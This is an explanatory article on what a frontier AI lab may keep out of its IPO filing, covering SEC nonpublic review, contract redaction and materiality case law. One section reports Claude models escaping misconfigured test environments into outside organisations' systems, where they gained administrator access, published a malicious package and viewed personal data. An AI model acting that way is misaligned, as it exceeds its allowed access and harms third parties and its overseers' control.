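# What a frontier AI lab may withhold from its IPO prospectus: redacted contracts, trade secrets and security limits

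## The prospectus, its exhibits and the ways a company can keep something private

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before holding one in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. US companies generally use Form S-1 for this. The registration statement includes the prospectus, which goes to investors, and the exhibits, which are separate documents such as the company's charter and important contracts. Anyone can read all of it for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

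In 2026 these rules began to apply to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has sent the SEC a draft that is still private. A frontier lab has many things it would rather not disclose. It buys computing power under contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, trains models by methods its rivals would like to copy, and may know things about its models that would help an attacker. Some of its work may also involve national security. Securities law requires the company to disclose some of this information and lets it withhold the rest, under different rules for different kinds of secret.

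### What the filing contains, and what the SEC does with it

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a typical layout. It opens with a glossary and a summary. The risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value, begin on page 26 and take up nearly forty pages. The prospectus then explains how the company will use the money it raises. Any prospectus must also describe the business, discuss the company's results, describe the directors and their pay, set out the rights attached to the shares and include audited financial statements.

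The exhibits are in a second part of the form and include the charter, the agreement with the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), a lawyer's opinion that the shares are valid, and any material contracts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably weigh in deciding whether to buy. Companies black out parts of exhibits but hardly ever parts of the prospectus, because they can choose the prospectus's wording, while a contract is already written and includes another party's name and prices.

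The SEC reads all this but does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of SpaceX's prospectus states that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved of these securities", and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

Before 1933 the states wrote most of the country's securities law, and many of them, starting with Kansas in 1911, let an official block an offering he thought unfair or unsound. The federal Securities Act of 1933 instead requires a company to tell buyers what they need to know, and leaves them free to make bad investments. Some states went on judging offerings for decades. Massachusetts, for example, barred the sale of Apple's shares to its residents in 1980 because it considered them too risky. In 1996 Congress stopped states from doing this for shares on the national exchanges.

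According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company generally elects the majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to SpaceX's, Elon Musk holds shares with ten votes each and can settle any question that needs shareholder approval. An official with the power to judge the merits of these arrangements might well have objected to either, but the SEC's concern is whether the prospectus describes them properly. Investors therefore get little protection from the state beyond the document itself and a right to sue if it misleads them, so a gap in the document matters more than it would if the government had vetted the investment.

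### Five ways to keep something back

Press reports tend to conflate several kinds of secrecy. A headline about "confidential SEC paperwork" usually refers to nonpublic review, in which the company sends the SEC a draft registration statement and the staff comment on it before the public sees it. The draft becomes public if the offering goes ahead, although the headline can sound as though the company has permission to hide something permanently.

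When a company redacts a contract, it files the contract but removes certain terms and marks where they were. Since 2019, companies have been able to do this without asking the SEC first, under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what a filing must contain. Companies can still apply for formal permission through an older route, the confidential treatment order.

A company may also decide that it need not file a contract at all, because the contract is ordinary for its business or too small to matter. In that case, not even a redacted copy appears on EDGAR.

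A company can also give information to SEC staff alone. Under Rule 83, it marks the material and asks the SEC to withhold it from anyone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. Rule 418 lets the staff ask for background to a filing, such as the data behind a claim about market share, and the company can ask for that material back afterwards.

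The last way is to write in general terms, which needs no procedure. The company may tell investors that it depends on "a limited number of suppliers" without naming them or saying what they charge.

| Way of withholding | Who decides | How long it lasts | What the public finally sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpublic review of a draft | The company, on conditions set by SEC staff | Until at least 15 days before the roadshow; possibly for good if the company drops the offering | The registration statement and the earlier drafts |
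| Redacted exhibit | The company, though SEC staff can object | No fixed end | The contract, with marked gaps |
| Contract not filed | The company, though SEC staff can object | As long as the rules do not require filing | Nothing, or a description in the prospectus |
| Information for SEC staff alone | The company asks; under Rule 83 the SEC decides if someone requests the material | Ten years under Rule 83, renewable; under Rule 418 the company may get the material back | Usually nothing |
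| General wording | The company, within the limits of the law on misleading statements | No fixed end | A true but unspecific sentence |

The most useful distinction for a reader of the filing is whether they can tell that something was withheld. A redacted contract shows where the gaps are, and an analyst can often tell from the surrounding clauses that a missing term is a price or a quantity. With a vague sentence, a reader can't tell whether the company is withholding anything. Redactions get the most attention, but they are probably the easiest of these forms of withholding to challenge, since everyone can see that something is missing.

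### How nonpublic review works

Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) recounts that for most of the history of the 1933 Act, an ordinary US company going public had to file its first registration statement, and every amendment, in public. Its rivals could study its finances while it was still answering the SEC's questions. If the market worsened and the company gave up the offering, it had disclosed this information without raising any money.

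Congress changed this in 2012 with the JOBS Act, which created the "emerging growth company", broadly one with less than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue, and let such companies submit drafts confidentially under Section 6(e) of the Securities Act. The SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company using this right must publish its drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which managers and bankers pitch the shares to investors. In 2017 the SEC's staff offered much the same treatment to every company planning an IPO (Fried Frank, 2025).

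On 3 March 2025 the SEC staff widened the policy again. Previously, a company that was already public could submit a draft only within about a year of its first registration. *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that this time limit has been removed. Little changed for first offerings, and Grant Thornton confirms that the 15-day rule still applies to them. The change matters more after an IPO, because SpaceX or Anthropic can now prepare a further sale of shares in private however many years later. Later sales also need much shorter public notice, which the 2017 policy set at 48 hours before the registration took effect.

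The company sends the SEC a substantially complete draft, with a cover letter promising to file publicly on time. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of staff answers to common questions, explains that the draft needs no signatures, auditor's consent or fee, because the company has legally "submitted" it but not yet "filed" it. Staff send comments and the company revises the draft, often several times. The version it then files publicly must be complete, with signed audit reports and exhibits, and the earlier drafts must be published alongside it. Readers can compare the versions to see what the company added or removed during the review. The SEC publishes its letters to and from the company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

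None of the big AI labs is an emerging growth company. SpaceX and Anthropic both left that box unchecked on their forms, and OpenAI's revenue is far above the limit. Section 6(e)(2) protects the drafts of emerging growth companies by statute, but other companies, including these labs, rely on a staff policy, and the staff advise them to consider a Rule 83 request as well. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) promises confidentiality only "subject to the provisions of applicable law", and refers to FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

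A company can weaken that protection by speaking publicly about its offering. Rule 135 allows a limited public notice of a planned offering, but the SEC staff warn in their answers that a public statement may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft from someone who requests it under FOIA. Anthropic nonetheless published a Rule 135 notice on the day it submitted its draft, and OpenAI announced its own submission a week later. The risk to Anthropic was probably slight because its draft was going to become public within months anyway. OpenAI's draft may remain unpublished for much longer, which leaves more time for someone to request it and contest the SEC's decision.

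The SEC could also change the policy with little formal process. The 2017 text reserves the staff's right to limit or end it, and Hughes Hubbard (2025) notes that the SEC made the 2025 expansion by press release, outside formal rulemaking. More changes may follow. According to Paul Weiss, the SEC proposed an overhaul of securities offerings on 19 May 2026, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, has asked for comments on how to modernise the IPO process.

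### Leaks, and the timetable of the three labs

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026 and had begun its roadshow by 8 June. The public had 23 days to read the filing before the shares began trading on 12 June.

Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June and published its S-1 on 26 October, after 21 weeks of private review. Its roadshow notice of 10 November proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The notice came 15 days after the public filing, the earliest date the rule allowed. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, which permits sales, and Anthropic set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and its selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026). It was the largest IPO ever, ahead of SpaceX's. *Anthropic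 begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of the shares were for retail investors. These buyers have no private access to the company, and they had a little over three weeks to learn what they could from the filing.

In late September, about four weeks before the public S-1, Reuters reported figures from Anthropic's confidential prospectus. 龙 summarised the story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The draft showed agreements to rent computing power from SpaceX for up to $84.5 billion through 2029, most of it cancellable at 90 days' notice, and at least $518 billion of spending on AI infrastructure over ten years.

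SpaceX had already disclosed an earlier version of the deal in its own IPO filing in May, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for up to three years, or about $45 billion. Anthropic's shareholders and competitors could therefore read what it was paying SpaceX before Anthropic had sent the SEC a draft. A lab can't keep a contract's terms private if the other party has to disclose them. The Chinese article describes the $84.5 billion deal as a new agreement, so the increase from $45 billion doesn't show that SpaceX understated anything in May.

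Nonpublic review doesn't prevent leaks. The policy governs only what the SEC does with a draft, and bankers, lawyers and auditors work on the same document for months. A leak is also hard for the company to answer. The law bars it from offering shares before it files publicly, and the SEC staff do not count a draft as a filing, so if a newspaper prints an alarming number, the company has to be careful about responding with reassuring ones.

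OpenAI announced its confidential draft IPO filing on 8 June, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. The submission date is not public. Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, which carries a fuller version of the statement, reports only that OpenAI had "recently submitted" the draft.

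In September OpenAI ruled out an IPO in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the decision to concern over the pace of AI development, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes the chief executive calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". As of 5 December 2026 OpenAI has published no registration statement. Under the SEC staff's 2017 policy, a company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow or, if there is none, 15 days before the date it wants its registration to take effect. If OpenAI drops the offering, it will have neither date and so no deadline under the policy for publishing its drafts. The staff's timetable for releasing their letters would not start either, because it runs from the date the registration takes effect.

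## When a secret is material and cannot be kept

Nonpublic review only postpones disclosure. Once the registration statement is public, the company needs another ground for leaving a fact out, and its lawyers will first ask whether the fact is material.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and then proposed to take over all its assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders before the vote left out facts about how much control National already had. The appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in trivia. It instead required a substantial likelihood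 that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important or, put another way, that the fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely magnitude for the company. Basic had denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in between sued. The Court rejected Basic's argument that talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on price and structure. A merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even talks that will probably fail can be material.

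A frontier lab's worst risks are unlikely but enormous. In an invented example, a company worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $300 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) gives a valuation of about $2 trillion for Anthropic's debut, at which the same loss would be 0.15%. Share prices often move by more than that in a day, and accountants commonly start from the rule of thumb that an error under 5% is immaterial.

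An expected loss of 0.2% may still be material. A 1% chance of losing a fifth of the company has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $3 billion, but most investors would prefer the certain loss. Diversified investors can tolerate a risk confined to one company, but a serious AI accident would probably hurt other AI shares at the same time. Insurance may not help much either. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

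The 1% is also a guess, since there is no long record of such accidents. A buyer most needs to know how far the company's own estimate differs from the market's. If the market assumes 1% but the company's undisclosed tests suggest 5%, the expected loss is $12 billion higher than the market assumes, a difference equal to 0.8% of the company's value.

Courts and regulators also consider what kind of fact is at issue. SEC staff warned in 1999 that a company can't rely on the 5% rule alone, because a small misstatement may, for example, hide an unlawful payment or turn a loss into a profit. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test of whether a fact is material. A drug maker had received a handful of reports that its cold remedy destroyed people's sense of smell, and it argued that the reports were too few to be statistically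 significant. The remedy brought in about 70% of the company's sales, so investors would have wanted to know about even weak evidence against it.

Materiality covers only harm to the investment. If an accident cost the world $1 trillion and the company $5 billion, a court would consider the $5 billion and any damage to the company's prospects. Securities law can therefore force a lab to disclose a danger to the public only to the extent that the danger also threatens the value of its shares.

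### When silence is lawful

A company may sometimes stay silent even about a material fact. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. In a later case, an investor, Moab, sued Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Moab accused Macquarie of concealing how IMO 2020, an upcoming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, would affect its business. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their results. The appeals court held that a breach of Item 303 could support a fraud claim, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision (Justia, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, 2024).

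Moab had sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's general rule against misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, the justices held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. They described half-truths as statements that give "the truth only so far as it goes" and omit a critical qualification (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024). In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

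Under the ruling, investors can still sue when a breach of Item 303 creates a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303, according to the official summary in Midpage's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*.

The Macquarie ruling also gives little protection to a company holding an IPO. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court supported its reading of Rule 10b-5(b) by pointing to the different wording of Section 11(a) of the Securities Act. Section 11 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one needed to keep its other statements from misleading. It also lets them sue if the company left out a material fact "required to be stated therein". If Item 303 requires a company to disclose a known trend and the prospectus omits it, buyers can sue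 even if the omission doesn't make any other statement misleading.

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| Pure omissions | Not covered | Covered if the SEC's rules require the fact |
| State of mind | The investor must show intent or recklessness | The company is liable even for an honest mistake |
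| Reliance | The investor must show it or get the benefit of a presumption | Usually unnecessary, but buyers must trace their shares to the offering |
| Possible defendants | Whoever made the statement | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors for their own parts |

Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. It can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the share price to fall. Damages per share can't exceed the offering price, so the theoretical maximum for Anthropic's IPO is about $93.5 billion, the value of all the shares sold. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for their forecasts, but excluded IPOs.

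Rule 408, the SEC's half-truth rule for registration statements, requires a company to add any further material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. Neither Rule 408 nor Section 11 creates a duty to disclose every material fact, so a company can keep a material secret if no SEC item calls for it and nothing in the filing is misleading without it. A frontier lab probably has little room to keep serious risks secret, though, because Item 105 requires companies to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky.

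### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Much of what a lab writes about safety is opinion. The leading case on opinions under Section 11 is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for a 2005 share sale that it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers.

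The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reader of "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company has a reasonable basis for that belief. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the opinion could mislead by omission. The company doesn't have to report every doubt, because reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing facts on both sides. The Court thought one junior lawyer's disagreement, for instance, might not need to be disclosed.

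Suppose a lab writes that it believes its safeguards are adequate. An investor would assume that tests on the lab's current models supported this belief. The statement could mislead if the lab had tested only an older model, or if its red team, the staff who attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had regularly defeated the safeguards. It would probably not mislead if one researcher had objected and the lab had considered and answered the objection. The lab could also state the basis for its opinion, such as "in tests on last year's models", so that investors would know how much weight to give it.

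Anthropic made a much weaker claim about its safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that they "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This claim is easy to defend in court because the company promised investors almost nothing.

### "This is confidential, so we need not disclose it"

A company's managers might hope that secrets are generally exempt from disclosure. They would argue that the law does not make companies publish confidential information, so the prospectus may leave it out.

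Information can be material even if publishing it might help a rival or an attacker, or breach a contract with a customer. Materiality depends on how much the information would matter to an investor, and the Court in *Basic* considered a company's wish for secrecy irrelevant to that question. The most closely guarded facts are often the ones investors would most like to have, because information that is valuable to a rival tends to affect the value of the company.

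The law sometimes requires companies to publish confidential information. The SEC has written specific exceptions, but they are limited. For example, a company may redact a contract term only if the term is not material. Confidentiality is not among the defences listed in Section 11. A nondisclosure agreement can't override a federal duty to disclose, and most make an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

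Even where no disclosure item requires the secret, the company can't publish a sentence that is misleading without it. For example, a lab might write in its prospectus that "independent experts test our models before release" when those experts found a serious fault in the latest model and the lab released it anyway. The experts' report may be confidential for good reasons, but a reader of that sentence will still assume that the lab acts on what the experts find.

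The company can then disclose the fact, reword the prospectus or delay the offering. Rewording may mean deleting the line about the experts, if no rule requires it, or disclosing the fault without the details an attacker would want. Anthropic made a partial disclosure in its S-1. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new frontier model because it needed to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The company didn't identify the model or say when the delay happened. Investors learn that security can delay the product and roughly for how long, which is probably most of what they need.

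Rewording can't protect a secret when the sensitive detail is itself what matters to investors. If a lab knew that its main product had a flaw it couldn't fix, a sentence about "technical challenges" would be a half-truth. The lab would have to disclose the substance of the flaw or wait to sell shares until the flaw was public or no longer mattered. A lab that stays private can stay silent about more, but it still can't make false statements, as the SEC's fraud case against the blood-testing company Theranos showed.

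### Warning of something that has already happened

In risk factors, companies often describe events that "may" or "could" happen. If such an event has already happened to the company, the warning can mislead readers even if it is true as a prediction.

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the flaw without telling the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its last annual report that such problems could damage the business, and its next two quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors to sue over those reports in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It held that describing a risk only as something that might happen can mislead investors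 when the company knows it has already happened. Fixing the flaw did not excuse Alphabet, the court reasoned, because the discovery could still damage a business that depended on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its users' data, which could hurt its business. Investors alleged that it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook replied that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. The majority held that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could mislead investors even if the company didn't yet know how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling and heard argument in November 2024, but dismissed the case later that month without deciding it.

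Other courts are more forgiving. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in 2015 that risk warnings are about the future and shouldn't be read as a report on the present, and a New York trial judge took a fairly lenient view of the software company SolarWinds' warnings in 2024. This approach makes some practical sense, because a large company repels or suffers small intrusions all the time and can't list every one. But the materiality requirement already excludes the trivial ones. An ordinary reader takes "this could happen" to mean that it hasn't, so the Ninth Circuit seems right to treat such a warning as misleading when the company knows of a specific and serious event.

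Both rulings came early in the cases, when judges assume that the investors' allegations are true, and both arose under Rule 10b-5. IPO buyers can sue under Section 11, which doesn't require them to prove intent. Anthropic's head office is in San Francisco, where federal trial judges would have to follow the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* decisions.

### The break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic faced this problem while SEC staff were reviewing its draft. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude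 Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

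The S-1 describes these incidents as actual events. According to Radar Digital, it attributes them to the misconfigured tests and reports that the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one case an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator privileges, changed settings and looked at someone's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified those affected, suspended some cybersecurity tests and temporarily stopped some of its riskier training environments. It also wrote that it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

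Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic describes the broader danger as a future possibility. According to ABC News, it warns that AI systems could do harm on their own and "at scale", with no person involved. On its own, that warning would look a lot like Alphabet's, since Claude had already taken harmful actions that nobody had asked for. But an investor who sued over the wording would probably struggle, because courts read a prospectus as a whole and this one discloses the break-ins. Harm "at scale" is also worse than anything that happened in the four tests, so it is fair to call it a future risk.

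Leaving the break-ins out of the prospectus would have been a needless risk for Anthropic. Their direct costs were probably trivial for a company with $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year, but their materiality also depends on what they suggest about later incidents and on how much customers care about safety when they choose Claude. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats failures by AI agents as an operational risk that grows as the agents get access to more real systems. He says this risk could hurt investors through legal liability, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers, and he advises them to look in the S-1 for material safety incidents. On that reasoning, a court could well have found the break-ins material. Anthropic might have argued that they were already part of the total mix of information because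 it had published them, but it would have been relying on buyers, many of them retail investors, to have read two blog posts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its published rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company said it made the change to reflect uncertainty, and that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". A prospectus that gave investors only the words "very low" would be a problem under *Omnicare*, because it would omit the company's reduced confidence in that opinion.

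Some readers still found the S-1 too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. A mild tone alone is unlikely to support a lawsuit if the filing discloses the facts, though readers need patience to find them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing runs to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risk. That is close to the flood of information the Court worried about in *TSC*.

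The missed fourth incident also shows why Section 11 is so strict on the company itself. If Anthropic had gone public in August and told investors that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, it would have given the wrong number in good faith. An honest mistake like that is a defence under Rule 10b-5, but under Section 11 Anthropic would have been liable to buyers if a court found the error material and the shares fell because of it. Even the wider search didn't cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A lab that gives investors an incident count therefore needs to tell them which tests it searched.

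## How a company redacts a contract it must file

Until 2019 a company needed the SEC's permission to leave terms out of a contract it had to file. Now it decides for itself which terms to remove, and the SEC can check its choices afterwards.

### From permission to self-certification

The older system uses two rules that are still in force. Rule 406 covers registration statements and other filings under the Securities Act, and Rule 24b-2 covers the regular reports of companies that are already public. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) explains how to apply. The company files the contract on EDGAR with the sensitive terms removed and the gaps marked, and sends the SEC's secretary a paper application with a complete copy. In the application, the company must name the FOIA exemption it relies on, justify how long it wants the terms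 kept confidential, and explain why investors don't need them. It must also agree that the SEC may share the terms with other agencies and Congress.

The staff raise any questions by telephone and the company answers in writing. If the staff are satisfied, they issue an order and post it with the company's other filings. If they refuse, the company can ask the SEC's commissioners to review the decision. The terms stay private at least until the application is settled.

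The SEC can promise secrecy only where a FOIA exemption allows it. Companies usually rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information. From 1974, courts generally held that information in a case like this was "confidential" only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, so a company that wanted to hide a price had to argue that publishing it would cause such harm.

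In March 2019 the SEC decided to let companies redact material contracts without applying for permission first, starting on 2 April, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019). A company could now remove a term if it was not material and if publishing it would probably cause the company competitive harm, without having to prove either point in advance. The law firm Cravath called the end of compulsory applications the "most conspicuous and welcome change" in the SEC's package of amendments. The SEC said in its release, which Skadden (2020) quotes, that the amendments did not affect what a company may redact or the "fundamental disclosure obligations" it owes its shareholders.

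Three months later the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food stamp programme each year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because doing so would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because the text of Exemption 4 does not mention competitive harm. It held that business information is confidential at least when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner gave it to the government "under an assurance of privacy" (quoted in Troutman Pepper, 2020). Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, would still have required genuine harm to the owner.

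In November 2020 the SEC rewrote its redaction rule to match. The current text of Item 601(b)(10)(iv), which Deloitte's *Subpart 229.600* reproduces, lets a company redact a term only if the term is "not material" and the company "customarily and actually treats that information as private or confidential". The SEC left out the Court's words about an assurance of privacy, which would make little sense for a term the SEC has never received.

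| | Application under Rule 406 or 24b-2 | Redacted exhibit, 2019 wording | Redacted exhibit, current wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides first | SEC staff | The company | The company |
| May the company omit a material term? | No | No | No |
| What else must be true | A FOIA exemption applies | Publication would probably cause the company competitive harm | The company customarily and actually keeps the term private |
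| When the SEC gets the complete contract | With the application | If staff ask | If staff ask |
| When the secrecy ends | On the date in the order, unless the SEC extends it | No set date | No set date |

The 2020 change in wording removed a real limit on redaction. A company no longer needs a reason to fear a term's publication, as long as it normally keeps such terms private. Most large companies keep nearly all their commercial terms private, and their contracts usually oblige them to. Almost any price in a frontier lab's contracts would meet that condition, so the main limit now is that the redacted term must be immaterial.

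### The SEC's proposals of 2026

None of the deregulation the SEC has proposed this year appears to change the redaction test. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026), the offering reform proposed on 19 May would let more companies use the shorter Form S-3, let more of them complete Form S-1 by referring to earlier filings, and override state registration requirements. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), released in November, lists Item 601 among the rules it would amend, but its summary covers only pay, so the changes to Item 601 presumably concern exhibits such as pay plans.

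A broader SEC review could go further. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited comments by 13 April on all of Regulation S-K except executive pay, which the SEC was already working on. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* reports that the SEC has since received more than 100 letters. A few commenters ask for a "materiality overlay", a general permission to omit immaterial information even when a specific item of Regulation S-K requires it.

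An overlay would not let a company hide a material price, but it might weaken the safeguards around immaterial ones. A company could argue that it no longer had to show that it kept a term private, or even mark where it had removed the term. Without those marks, redactions would be harder to challenge. For now, the overlay is only a suggestion from commenters.

### The procedure today

When a lab must file a contract for computing power, its lawyers pick out the terms that either side wants to hide, usually with the supplier's lawyers. They check that each term is not material and that the company actually keeps it private. The rule allows them to remove only "specific provisions or terms", so they should take out a number and leave the sentence around it.

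To redact a term, a company must actually treat it as private. A price that its chief executive has mentioned in an interview is no longer private, however carefully the company guards its other prices, and neither is a term that the other party has published. *Adding it Up*, published in November by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It counted 18 relationships and found that both sides had named four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. In those four cases, at least, Anthropic's lawyers had to check what the other company was telling its own shareholders.

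Two other parts of Item 601 let a company remove material without applying the redaction test. It may delete personal details such as bank account numbers and home addresses. It may also leave out whole schedules, the attachments at the back of a contract, if any material information in them is disclosed elsewhere. It must briefly list what the missing schedules cover and give the SEC a copy if asked. In a chip contract, the schedules may well hold the technical specifications and delivery dates, so the list is worth reading as carefully as the contract.

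The company then marks its redactions in three places. The first page of the exhibit must carry a prominent statement, which lawyers call the legend, that the company has left out information that is not material and is of a type it treats as private or confidential. The company puts brackets wherever it has removed a term. The exhibit index, which lists everything attached to the registration statement, must show which exhibits are incomplete. Skadden (2024) confirms that the company does not submit an application for the redactions. The SEC receives the same redacted copy as the public.

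If the staff ask, the company must "promptly" supply the complete contract and its analysis of why the redacted terms are immaterial and confidential. A sensible company writes that analysis when it makes the redactions, because one written after the staff object will be less convincing.

The company's reply contains the information it wanted to hide, so it normally asks for protection from FOIA requests under Rule 83. The redaction rule allows this for as long as the SEC has the papers. If the company has followed the right procedure, the staff return or destroy the papers when they finish, and the SEC then has nothing to release. If the company instead applies for an order, the SEC keeps a complete copy, which it may share with Congress.

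If the staff disagree with a redaction, they can require the company to amend its filing and restore any term whose removal its analysis does not "adequately" support. The staff don't have to prove that the term is material, because the company has to justify each redaction. The company can respond with a better argument or restore part of the text. Unlike the guidance on applications, the redaction rule does not describe a formal refusal that the company can appeal to the commissioners.

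During an IPO, the SEC staff also have leverage because delay hurts the company. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the usual clause that delays the registration until the company files a further amendment or the SEC sets a date, and the company cannot sell shares before then. A lab with bankers waiting and a market that might worsen will probably disclose a disputed price rather than lose a week trying to keep it redacted.

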